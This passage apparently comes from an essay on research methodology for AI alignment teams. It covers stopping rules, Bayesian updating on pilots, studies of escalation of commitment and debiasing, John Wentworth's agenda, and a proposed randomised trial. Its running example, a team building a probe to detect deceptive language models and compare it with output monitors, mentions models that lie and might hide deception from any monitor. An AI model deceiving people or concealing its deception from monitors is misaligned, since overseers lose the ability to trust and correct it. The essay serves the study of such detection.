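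The Cogitate results suggest another term for the agreement. Before the test, each side must list every flaw that would lead it to dismiss the result, and the two sides must either fix each flaw or agree on how much of it they can tolerate. The team writes that a monitor could win only because the model's lies are obvious from the text. So the arbiter asks five people to read a sample of the deceptive transcripts, and if they spot more than half of the lies, she replaces the set before the test. The critic writes that the probe might detect the style of the prompts rather than deception, so the arbiter uses the same kinds of prompt for honest and deceptive transcripts. If she ends up with too few usable transcripts, the test is void and neither side may claim a win.

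The work is limited to twelve weeks. The two sides will publish one paper whatever the result, and each may add a page of interpretation under its own name. The team then decides what to do with its agenda, without a vote from the critic.

A week after the result, each side writes down its new probability for step three, and the paper prints it beside the one that side had promised. A side that moved noticeably less than it promised must name something about the test that it could not have known when it signed.

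## Turning objections into tests and stopping rules

The probe team now has objections from its premortems, its lists of contrary reasons and its critic. These objections may lower the team's confidence without changing what it does, as premortems did in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, so the team has to tie each one to an action it will take.

### Sorting the objections

The team sorts the objections by when evidence could settle them.

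| Group | The probe team's example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Already answered | Running a probe on every output will cost too much | Writes down the answer, which is that a probe reuses computation the model performs anyway |
| Testable soon | A monitor that reads only outputs will catch the same lies | Designs a test and writes down what each result would mean |
| Testable only late | The tool will fail on models far more capable than today's | Looks for an earlier sign |
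| Untestable | A clever enough model could hide its deception from any tool | Allows for it in the probability and asks the critic for a version that predicts something |

A team that wants to keep its agenda will be tempted to call too many objections answered. An objection counts as answered only if the answer is a fact an outsider could check today. "We plan to add harder examples next year" is a promise, so the objection stays open.

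Even when an objection can't be settled until the distant future, the team can often partly test it now. If the tool's lead over an output monitor shrinks with each larger model the team tries, that is a bad sign for even larger models. The team can also ask developers how many false alarms they would tolerate, years before any of them has to act on a warning.

An untestable objection may still be true. The chance that a model could hide its deception perfectly is a good reason to give the second step a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.9. But this objection can't be part of a stopping rule, because no result would count for or against it.

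The team will probably still have more tests than time, and it will be drawn to those that would make a good paper. It should rank them by whether any plausible result would change what it does next. Suppose the present agenda is worth 0.06 and the best other project for the same people is worth 0.04. (These and the other numbers for the probe team are invented.) Because the 0.06 is a product, the team would switch if any one step's probability fell by more than a third and the others stayed the same. Trying the tool on one more current model might lower the first step from 0.6 to 0.5 at worst. The agenda would still be worth 0.05, so the team would carry on and that test can wait. A comparison with output monitors could cut the third step's probability by more than half, so it should come first even if it takes longer.

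### A pilot on step three

Suppose instead that the critic turns down the joint test and the team runs its own six-week pilot, comparing its tool with an output monitor. Before the pilot starts, the team decides how far the tool must outperform the monitor to pass.

The team also writes down how likely a pass is in each case. If step three is true, it gives the tool a 0.8 chance of passing. The tool could still fail, because today's models may tell such obvious lies that a monitor catches them all. If step three is false, the chance of a pass is 0.3, since the tool might beat monitors now and lose its lead on more capable models. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of step three (S₃) after each result:

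P(S₃ | pass) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

P(S₃ | failure) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16

The probabilities of the other three steps multiply to 0.15. If the pilot doesn't change them, a pass raises the probability of the whole case from 0.06 to 0.096, and a failure lowers it to 0.024. Whether this difference matters depends on the alternative.

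| Value of the best alternative | After a pass (0.096) | After a failure (0.024) | Can the pilot change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Carry on | Carry on | No |
| 0.04 | Carry on | Switch | Yes |
| 0.10 | Switch | Switch | No, and the team should switch now |

The team's current project is worth 0.06 if it continues without running the pilot. The pilot gives the team an even chance of continuing with a project worth 0.096 or switching to an alternative worth 0.04, which averages 0.068. If the value of either project shrinks in proportion to the time the pilot takes, the pilot is worth running as long as it takes less than about 12% of the remaining time. With two years left on the grant, that is about twelve weeks, so a six-week pilot is acceptable.

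If the alternative is worth 0.02, the pilot might still improve the tool or help other researchers, but the team shouldn't describe it as a test of whether to continue. If nobody on the team can say whether the alternative is worth 0.02 or 0.04, they may learn more by spending a few days writing an impact case for the alternative than by running the pilot.

### Explaining away a failure

Now suppose the tool fails. By its own figures, the team should put step three at 0.16 and switch to the other project. At the next meeting, though, one engineer points out that the transcripts were short, and another says the model's lies were unusually clumsy. By the end everyone agrees that even a working tool would have failed this pilot 60% of the time, not 20%. The calculation becomes

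P(S₃ | failure) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36.

The whole case stands at about 0.055, which is still more than 0.04, and the team carries on.

Nobody has lied, the arithmetic is correct, and both complaints about the transcripts may be true. The team used 60%, but any figure above about 38% would have saved the agenda.

The new figure looks much less reasonable when the team applies it to a pass. If a working tool fails 60% of the time, it passes 40% of the time, and a tool that doesn't beat its rivals passes 30% of the time. A pass would then have raised the probability of step three only from 0.40 to 0.47, and the team would very likely have treated a pass as stronger evidence than that. On these figures the case would also have stayed above 0.04 whether the pilot passed or failed, so the pilot could not have changed the decision and the team had no reason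 to spend six weeks on it.

That is why the team must write down the likelihoods before it sees the result. It should write down the value of the alternative at the same time, because lowering that value from 0.04 to 0.02 after a failure would justify continuing the agenda just as well as changing the likelihoods would. The team should send a dated copy to the outside adviser.

Sometimes a team discovers afterwards that its test was broken. If a third of the "deceptive" transcripts turn out to be honest mistakes, nobody should trust the result, whether it was a pass or a fail. The team should therefore void the pilot and repeat it rather than reinterpret the result.

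### Evidence on binding oneself

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making decision makers respond to evidence that a project is failing. Setting minimum targets in advance, like the probe team's pass mark, was among the three most effective. So was making bad outcomes less threatening, which for a research team might mean a funder promising to keep paying salaries if the team drops its agenda.

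FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists only one attempt to repeat the work and marks it as failed. That attempt tested a different technique, holding people accountable for how they decide or for how things turn out, so it neither confirms nor refutes the finding about targets.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* presents a more serious challenge. In its controlled experiments, senior executives showed a strong bias towards staying with failing new products, and committing at launch to their own decision rule did little to help. The researchers attributed the rule's weak effect to the difficulty of writing an accurate stopping rule for a complex situation. Committing to an informed rule from outside worked better, reducing both the executives' distortion of new information and their tendency to stay with a losing product.

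An alignment agenda is at least as complex as a product launch, so the probe team should expect to write a poor rule if it works alone. It should ask someone outside the team to set the pass mark, or at least approve it, and the critic is an obvious choice.

It is also uncertain how common escalation of commitment is. The idea goes back to a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, in which people invested more in a failing course of action when they had chosen it themselves. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two replications, one with mixed results and one that failed. In the failed one, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), the 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. A later preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for the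 original result. If escalation is rarer than the textbooks suggest, stopping rules solve a smaller problem. But even a team that doesn't care about the money already spent can explain away a failed pilot because it likes its conclusion.

Some psychology researchers commit themselves before they have data by submitting a registered report. Reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

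The psychologists who wrote the ordinary papers are very unlikely to have been right 96% of the time. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that registered reports reduce both journals' tendency to publish negative results less often than positive ones and the false positives that come from researchers' choices during analysis. *An Excess of Positive Results* drew its ordinary papers at random, but nobody assigned researchers to a format, and some may have chosen a registered report because they doubted the hypothesis. A registered report also binds both the journal and the researcher, so the researcher can report a failure without losing the publication, a protection that a team doesn't get from a stopping rule it writes for itself.

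Neither Simonson and Staw's study nor the comparison of registered reports concerns alignment agendas.

### John Wentworth's Plan

John Wentworth is one of the few alignment researchers who have published a record of their own expectations that outsiders can check. He set out his agenda in *The Plan* at the end of 2021 and has written about its progress every year since.

Wentworth thinks ordinary trial and error won't make AI safe because researchers are too confused about what agents and goals are. His work centres on abstraction. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but after a short time anyone predicting its behaviour can use only its energy, volume and number of molecules. Any observer, human or machine, would therefore settle on the same summary. Wentworth hopes the same is true of many everyday concepts. If so, a mathematical theory of such summaries might let researchers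 find those concepts inside an AI system and direct the system towards a good goal.

| When | What Wentworth expected | What he later reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A better than even chance that the plan works in time | Somewhat more optimistic in 2022, below 50% in 2024 |
| 2021 | Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 | This "basically didn't happen" |
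| 2021 | Within about five years, the field agrees on its main questions and tools | Apparently ahead of schedule in 2022, a hope he had largely given up in 2024 |
| 2023 | If experiments on an image-generating network succeed, a simple product to test the theory on users | Three to four months of work that "did not work very well" |

Wentworth records his doubts and forecasts more candidly than most researchers. In *The Plan* (2022), he noted that his theory was moving faster than expected and its application more slowly, and called this a potential red flag for a theory that is losing touch with reality. He also gave a 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one or two years. A 40% forecast can fail without reflecting badly on the forecaster, and few of his colleagues give numerical forecasts of this kind.

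Some of Wentworth's record is harder to check. In 2022 he wrote that progress was in line with his estimate of eight years for the whole plan, but he had not published that estimate the year before. He also changed his standard for success. In 2022 he reported that one experiment on an image network had "worked quite well". When a reader asked how that experiment compared with the disappointing project described in *The Plan* (2024), Wentworth answered that the two had succeeded to about the same degree, but that he had set a much higher standard for the second. In the earlier test it was enough to move anything in the image in a natural way, while the later goal was closer to moving one person's head. Raising the standard was reasonable, but readers could not have known that he had done it, because he had not written the standard down.

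Wentworth calls that project a major mistake, mainly because he learned so little from its failure. He and his collaborator, David Lorell, had tried the easiest and crudest approach at every step, although they thought that even a correct theory normally needs many rounds of work before it is useful. In the terms used for the probe team's pilot, failure was likely whether the theory was right or wrong. If they had first written down how likely failure was in each case, they might have seen that only a success would be informative.

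None of the posts names a research result that would end the agenda. The original gives one condition for a large change of strategy, that advanced AI appears to be only 18 to 24 months away, and *The Plan* (2023) repeats it. The 2023 post's section on how he avoids losing contact with reality describes talking through difficult cases, testing ideas in small simulations and perhaps selling a product, but not what he would do if these kept going badly. In *The Plan* (2025) he writes that the plan "hasn't changed too much" and that he and Lorell are looking for their next foothold without yet knowing what it will be. He gives no odds. A year earlier he had estimated that the two of them needed to be three to four times as productive to feel on track, and one commenter complained that, judged against that estimate, he was not making much progress.

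Wentworth works this way on principle. He looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many different plans, so that his work keeps its value when a particular plan fails. In 2022 he changed his mind about which goal researchers should give an advanced AI, but his daily research stayed the same. He sees this as the method working as intended. But this robustness also means that very little evidence could count against the work.

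He also believes that even partial progress on these foundations is worth far more than the same effort spent on anything else. If that is right, he doesn't need a stopping rule based on his results. Like the probe team with an alternative worth 0.02, he could make the same choice even if his odds fell a long way. His decision then depends entirely on his low opinion of other people's approaches, so a critic would do better to ask what evidence would change that opinion than to request another experiment on abstraction.

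### The case against rigid rules

Good research often looks like failure early on. If Wentworth had promised in 2021 to stop unless he had an efficient algorithm by the middle of 2022, he would have stopped before developing natural latents, the framework he introduced in 2023. Natural latents are summaries that one can work out from many separate parts of a system and that account for what the parts have in common. He considers them the main advance of the agenda so far. Some commenters on the 2025 post doubt that they are important, but stopping in 2022 would have left that question open.

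Another alignment researcher, Steven Byrnes, studies how drives such as compassion might work in the brain. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he describes a sketch of these drives, finished by the start of 2025, as huge progress after years of work. He says the following year felt like "laboriously wading through mud". A funder who judged him on either year alone would have been misled.

A rule of stopping after any failed pilot would sometimes kill a good project. Even on the probe team's original figures, step three is true in 16% of the cases in which the pilot fails. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who study innovation managers, distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one too soon, and find that each mistake affects later decisions differently. A team is much less likely to discover that it stopped too soon than that it persisted too long, because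 nobody runs the experiments that would have succeeded. Ngo argues that the best science has uses nobody can foresee, which is another reason to worry about stopping too soon, at least for work that a team has labelled as exploratory.

These are good reasons to reject a rule that ends an agenda automatically, but a rule can instead require the team to stop and let someone else review the work. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article on big projects that go wrong, includes both redirecting a project and abandoning it among the ways to reduce commitment. A study by Dunegan in a working organisation conditionally supports the idea that the person who made the first decision should not make the later one.

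A review can become a formality, though, especially if the team picks a friendly reviewer and carries on working in the meantime. So the probe team's rule has to settle in advance what happens if the reviewers are unsure:

1. **Trigger.** The pilot misses the pass mark that our critic approved, or we have no result by 1 March 2027.
2. **Pause.** Until the review is over, we hire nobody and start no new work on the tool.
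3. **Reviewers.** Our outside adviser and a researcher who has no connection with our agenda will decide within three weeks. They will see the likelihoods and the value of the alternative that we wrote down before the pilot.
4. **Default.** We switch to the alternative unless the reviewers find that the pilot was broken in a way that would also have spoiled a pass, or that a second pilot is worth the time.
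5. **Limit.** We may run one more pilot on new data. If the tool fails again, we switch.

The deadline in the first clause is there because a team that expects bad news can always find a reason to postpone the test.

The same arithmetic sets the limit of one more pilot. After one failure, the probability of step three is 0.16. If a second pilot has the same likelihoods and doesn't share the first one's flaws, a pass would raise step three to 0.34 and the whole case to about 0.051, enough to justify carrying on. After two failures, a third pilot could not change the decision. Step three would be at about 0.05, and even a pass would raise the whole case to only 0.019, less than half the value of the alternative.

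## How far the evidence carries over to alignment researchers

The probe team's procedure rests on experiments with students, managers, army cadets and car mechanics. None tested alignment researchers judging their own agendas. The Forecasting Research Institute's project did include AI safety researchers, but they were forecasting the risk of a catastrophe rather than assessing their own work. Applying the findings to an alignment agenda therefore means extrapolating to a situation that differs in several ways.

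### Four differences from the experiments

Differences between alignment researchers and the people studied can affect both how much a researcher needs a technique and how well it works. A very overconfident researcher has more to gain from listing reasons against her belief, but she may also dismiss them more quickly.

| Condition | Most experiments | An alignment researcher | Likely effect on the techniques (mostly inference) |
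|---|---|---|---|
| Personal stake | None, or a small payment | Years of work and the next grant | Weaker, especially for exercises done alone |
| Length of the plan | Hours to weeks | Years to decades | Weaker for imagining how it ends, stronger for changing course |
| Feedback | A score soon afterwards | Almost none on whether the risk fell | Weaker, because nobody learns which objections were right |
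| Community | Mostly strangers | Critics, funders and colleagues who know one another | Weaker for candour and independence, stronger for understanding |

Premortems may work less well when people have a personal stake in the plan, though the evidence is weak. They helped teams that were criticising somebody else's torpedo plan, but didn't change what people did in Gandhi and colleagues' studies, where the imagined failures were their own. The studies also differed in many other ways. If a personal stake does weaken premortems, the effect should be greatest when a researcher works alone, because nobody else can notice which objections she left out.

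The length of a research agenda probably makes a premortem harder to check but gives it more time to help. A panel could check the torpedo teams' risks against a historical case, but nobody can check a list of reasons why a detector failed to lower the risk in 2031. A researcher has years to act on her list, while most participants in the experiments had one chance to change a prediction or a plan. A premortem that changes nothing in the first week could still help if the team rereads the list a year later. No experiment on premortems lasted long enough to show this.

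Poor feedback clearly harms judgement in general. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which weather forecasters were well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Whether people can become experts seems to depend on how clear the feedback is, how often the outcome occurs and how many variables determine it. Feedback on how a research agenda affects the risk from AI is unclear, the outcome is rare, and many variables determine it. So it seems a team could run premortems for ten years without learning that it always overlooks the same kind of failure. The team can still get feedback on the early steps of its impact case, for example by recording whether the causes listed in its premortems explain the experiments that go wrong.

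A small community makes it easy to find people who understand the agenda and hard to find people who don't share its assumptions. Suppose five people estimate the probability of the probe team's third step, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they trained in the same places and read the same forum. (The correlation is invented.) If they are equally accurate, averaging their estimates reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

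n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7,

where n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation. Two equally accurate reviewers with nothing in common would do better than all five.

Critics may also be less candid. One who expects the team leader to review her next grant application has a reason to be gentle, even if her disagreement is as sincere as that of Nemeth's dissenters. But familiarity can also make criticism more persuasive, as it seems to have done for Rohin Shah's at Google DeepMind.

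### How well authors judge their own papers

Machine-learning conferences provide evidence about people in a situation closer to an alignment researcher's. Authors know their papers in detail, care whether they are accepted, and find out within a few months.

*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. They estimated how likely their papers were to be accepted, after reading in the question that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years. The median estimate was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8% of all submissions that year, and only 27% of the estimates were for papers it accepted, so the median was not high simply because people with better papers had responded.

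Predictions of up to about 35% were fairly accurate. Above that, the chance of acceptance stopped rising with the prediction, so authors who predicted 90% had their papers accepted about as often as authors who predicted 50%.

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, the squared difference between a stated probability of acceptance and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). Lower scores are better. Authors whom the conference had invited to oversee its reviewers averaged 0.33, and those it had invited as ordinary reviewers averaged 0.36. Answering 50% for every paper would have scored 0.25, better than either group's average.

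Luck explains some of the errors. Two independent committees reviewed a sample of the conference's papers and reached different decisions on 23% of them. But an author who knows that luck matters should predict a chance of acceptance closer to 25%, not 70%. A better explanation is that respondents may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, although the organisers had promised confidentiality. The survey also covered only about 27% of the possible author-paper pairs.

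Even with these doubts, the result is a warning for the probe team. These authors could see the success rate of earlier papers, and many must have had papers rejected before. The team has no such rate for alignment agendas and no past verdicts to learn from.

Authors did better when they compared their own papers with one another. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected rankings from 1,342 authors who had submitted at least two papers to the International Conference on Machine Learning. The conference accepted about 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest. Submitters were only slightly overconfident about their rankings. On average, they gave a 36.6% chance that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well as their highest-ranked one, and this happened for 42.2% of them.

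The rankings contained information that individual reviewers had missed. Su and colleagues adjusted the reviewers' scores just enough that they no longer contradicted the author's ranking. If four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, for example, but the author ranks the third above the second, both of those papers get 5.5 and the other scores stay the same. To test the method, they took one review of each paper, adjusted its score, and compared it with the average of that paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined the rankings of different co-authors.

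A follow-up study, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), found that the authors' rankings predicted citations over the next 16 months better than the review scores did. But citations measure attention, and an alignment paper can get plenty of attention without lowering any risk.

Authors' rankings were far from perfect. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher in 34% of cases. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed almost as often, in 32% of cases. At the Machine Learning conference, authors knew that their rankings wouldn't affect any decisions, and they might rank differently if something depended on it.

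The lesson for the probe team is to trust its members' comparisons more than their absolute numbers. The leader can ask everyone to rank the four steps from safest to weakest before anyone gives a probability. People who can't rank all four could sort them into groups instead. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the conference experiment, describes a similar option in which authors divide their papers into blocks and rank only the blocks.

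This is still an inference from papers to agendas. The authors compared finished papers that they had all helped to write. When the team decides whether to switch, it must compare an agenda it has worked on for years with one it has not started. Neither conference tested whether researchers can make that comparison fairly.

### Whether researchers change their minds

A poor forecaster can still be a good researcher if she responds properly to evidence. McDiarmid (2021), in *Pscyologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beleifs After Replication Evidence* (spelled as on the title page), tested how 1,096 psychologists respond to evidence. They read summaries of published findings that other researchers were about to retest, and estimated how likely each effect was to be real and more than trivial. Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the results of the retests and estimated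 again.

The psychologists changed their estimates substantially and in the right direction, but by less than a Bayesian model would predict from their earlier beliefs if the new results were taken at face value. They changed them too little by this standard whether the evidence should have raised or lowered their confidence. Motivated reasoning should mainly have limited the unwelcome changes, so the pattern looks more like general caution about new evidence. Personal investment in a finding did not seem to limit the changes either, and the psychologists changed their estimates about as much as they had predicted.

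Some caution may have been reasonable, because psychologists who have other evidence for an effect, or who doubt that a replication was faithful, have good reason to revise their beliefs less than the model implies. The replications were unusually clear evidence, since the researchers had fixed their methods in advance and used large samples from many laboratories. Alignment researchers seldom get a test like that, and they could more easily dispute a weaker one.

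Updating too little can change a decision when the options are close. The probe team calculated that a failed pilot should lower the probability of its third step from 0.4 to 0.16. The probability of the whole case would then be 0.16 × 0.15 = 0.024, below the 0.04 the team assigned to the best alternative, so it should switch. If the team moves only half as far, to 0.28, the probability of the whole case is 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.042, which is just above 0.04, and the team carries on.

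Researchers also lose confidence in their own work more often than their publications suggest. For the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own findings (*Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, 2021). The project accepted only cases in which the researcher took responsibility for a mistake in method or theory, and it received 13 statements.

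Richard Lucas describes the double standard that the consider-the-opposite prompt is meant to correct. He and a colleague had excluded some participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still finds that explanation compelling, but he admits they would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had been what they wanted. Tal Yarkoni now thinks that most of the conclusions in one of his papers on the brain were absurd. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more likely to be managers. Uri Simonsohn, an outsider, reanalysed a larger version of their data and found no such effect, and the three then wrote a paper together reporting the correction.

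Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey of 316 researchers, mostly in universities and research institutes. About 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of those losses were on the public record. Of the people who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough to make a statement, 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24% worried about how others would see it. The team recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, several of them devoted to methods or the study of judgement, so the share of all scientists who have lost confidence in a finding could be quite different.

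These people evidently could doubt their own work, but they often lacked a reason or a safe occasion to say so. That makes the private estimates and written reasons in the probe team's procedure look more useful, because some of the doubts it needs may already exist. It also makes published confidence a poor guide to what alignment researchers believe, particularly in a field where a co-author may be an employer next year. But the survey covered single findings, and a researcher can give up one paper without giving up the agenda that produced it.

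### Whether training lasts and carries over

Of the established professions, intelligence analysis probably requires the kind of judgement closest to that of alignment research. Analysts assess evidence that may be false, infer the intentions of people who want to deceive them, and estimate the probability of events that may be years away. They often get little feedback on whether they were right.

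Morewedge and colleagues quote an official US report from 2005 on the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Analysts accepted information that fitted the prevailing theory and discounted what contradicted it, partly because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before. Evidence that it had no weapons therefore looked like more concealment. An alignment researcher who expects models to hide their deception can dismiss a reassuring test in the same way. She may be right, but she should be able to say how an honest model's test results would differ from those of a model hiding its deception.

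An agency that funds research for US intelligence paid Morewedge and colleagues to find out whether training could reduce such biases. In their first experiment, people played a detective game called *Missing* for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. Both explained three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support one's existing beliefs. The game also made players practise and gave them feedback on their mistakes. The researchers tested everyone before the training, straight afterwards and eight weeks later.

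| Training | Fall in confirmation bias straight afterwards | Fall after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Game | d = 1.09 | d = 0.58 |
| Video | d = 0.38 | d = 0.26 |

Here d compares participants' scores with their scores before training. About half of the game's effect remained after eight weeks, and players also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught. The video was better at teaching people to recognise and name the biases, but the game did more to reduce them. So being able to define motivated reasoning may not make a researcher less prone to it.

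The participants were members of the public in Pittsburgh rather than analysts, and most had some college education. All of them received some training, so practice at the tests could explain part of the improvement. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviews an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues that supports this possibility. People who had watched an unrelated video showed less bias eight weeks later, although they improved less than people who had played a training game.

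A test taken in a laboratory also reminds people to watch for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed the reminder. Business students in Paris played *Missing* in sessions spread over several weeks. In an apparently unrelated class, 290 of them then decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure, a version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather.

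In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of students who had not yet played the training game chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. Trained students were therefore 19% less likely to make the wrong choice, which matches the figure in the journal's abstract. (Another copy of the paper gives 29%, which doesn't fit the percentages.) The study found no evidence that the effect was weaker among students who had played more than six weeks earlier.

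This is the most encouraging evidence that such training carries over to a new problem, although most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. The students also chose their own sessions, so more careful students may have signed up earlier, and the trained group scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues found that the result held when they adjusted for these scores, and also when they compared only students who had played within one to three days of the class. That makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

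Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that measured the effects of such training at least two weeks later. They found 12, and only the racing study tested whether people behaved differently in a realistic new situation. No follow-up lasted longer than 12 weeks. They conclude that there is "currently insufficient evidence" that such training will substantially improve decisions in real life. The difference between the groups in the racing study was about 13 percentage points, which is smaller than the 19% they treat as the share of students who benefited.

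The reviewers also suspect that training may teach people a trick, such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis when given one to test, without changing how they think otherwise. That might be enough for a research team, because premortems and listing contrary reasons work as prompts at the moment of decision. This is another reason for the probe team to build the prompts into its lab notes and calendar rather than send everyone on a course, although no study has compared the two.

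### A trial with research fellows

A randomised trial could replace some of this inference. Fellowship programmes in alignment research would be a good place to run one, since many people start projects at the same time, each with a plan to defend.

1. **Starting point.** Every fellow writes a two-page plan, an impact case with a probability for each step, and ten forecasts about the project that someone can check within a year.
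2. **Assignment.** A computer assigns half of the fellows at random to a 60-minute premortem. The other half spend 60 minutes on a neutral review, in which they summarise each part of the plan and list their next tasks. Everyone then has 30 minutes to revise the plan and the probabilities.
3. **Scoring the plans.** Experienced researchers read both versions of each plan, in random order and without dates. They judge which is better and by how much, without knowing the fellow's group or which version came first.
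4. **Later outcomes.** After one year and again after three, another panel that doesn't know the groups assesses what each fellow found out in the time available. The organisers also score the forecasts.
5. **Publication.** The organisers name one main outcome in advance and publish the result whatever it is.

The neutral review matters because an hour of rereading a plan may improve it regardless of the method used. Both groups must also answer the same questions the same number of times, because practice alone can reduce measured bias.

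Counting changes would be a poor way to score the plans, since a premortem could make fellows abandon good ideas as well as bad ones. The later panel should not score fellows on whether they finished their original projects, because a fellow who stops a hopeless project in the second week gains more from the exercise than one who completes it. Nobody can measure whether the fellows' work lowers the risk from AI, which is the outcome that matters most, so even a successful trial would show only that premortems improve research plans and the work that follows.

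The number of fellows needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to be able to detect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number in each group is approximately

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A medium effect of d = 0.5 requires about 64 people per group, after a small correction for estimating the spread from the data. A small effect of d = 0.2 requires about 393. For a yes-or-no outcome, detecting a difference as large as the one in the racing study would take about 194 per group.

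A programme that admits 40 fellows at a time would need four intakes to detect the medium effect and twenty to detect the small one, so several programmes would have to run the same trial and pool their results. The small effect would be worth detecting because a one-hour premortem takes about 0.2% of a twelve-week project, and even a slight improvement in the plan could justify the time.

A single intake would be too small to measure the benefit reliably. With 20 fellows in each group, a true effect of 0.2 would produce a significant result only about one time in ten. The measured effect would also have to be at least 0.64 to be significant, so a trial that found a significant benefit would exaggerate it at least threefold. Yarkoni gives this problem as one of his reasons for no longer trusting his brain study. A single intake would still be useful for checking whether the instructions make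 sense and whether assessors can guess which group a fellow was in.

The organisers can reduce the required sample by adjusting for each plan's initial score. If scores before and after the exercise have a correlation of 0.6, the sample size is multiplied by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which reduces it from 64 per group to about 41. But fellows who share an office will talk, and those in the neutral group may pick up the premortem from their neighbours. Assigning whole offices to one exercise or the other prevents this but requires a larger sample. With four fellows to an office and a correlation of 0.2 between their scores, the sample size is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, which raises the original 64 per group to about 103.

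Fellows also have less to lose than the people who most need testing. A fellow can drop a three-month project more easily than the probe team's leader can drop five years of work, so a good result among fellows might not apply to him. A funder could run a second trial among established researchers by randomly assigning new grant holders to the two exercises. The funder would have to promise that nobody who decides on renewals will see the lists.
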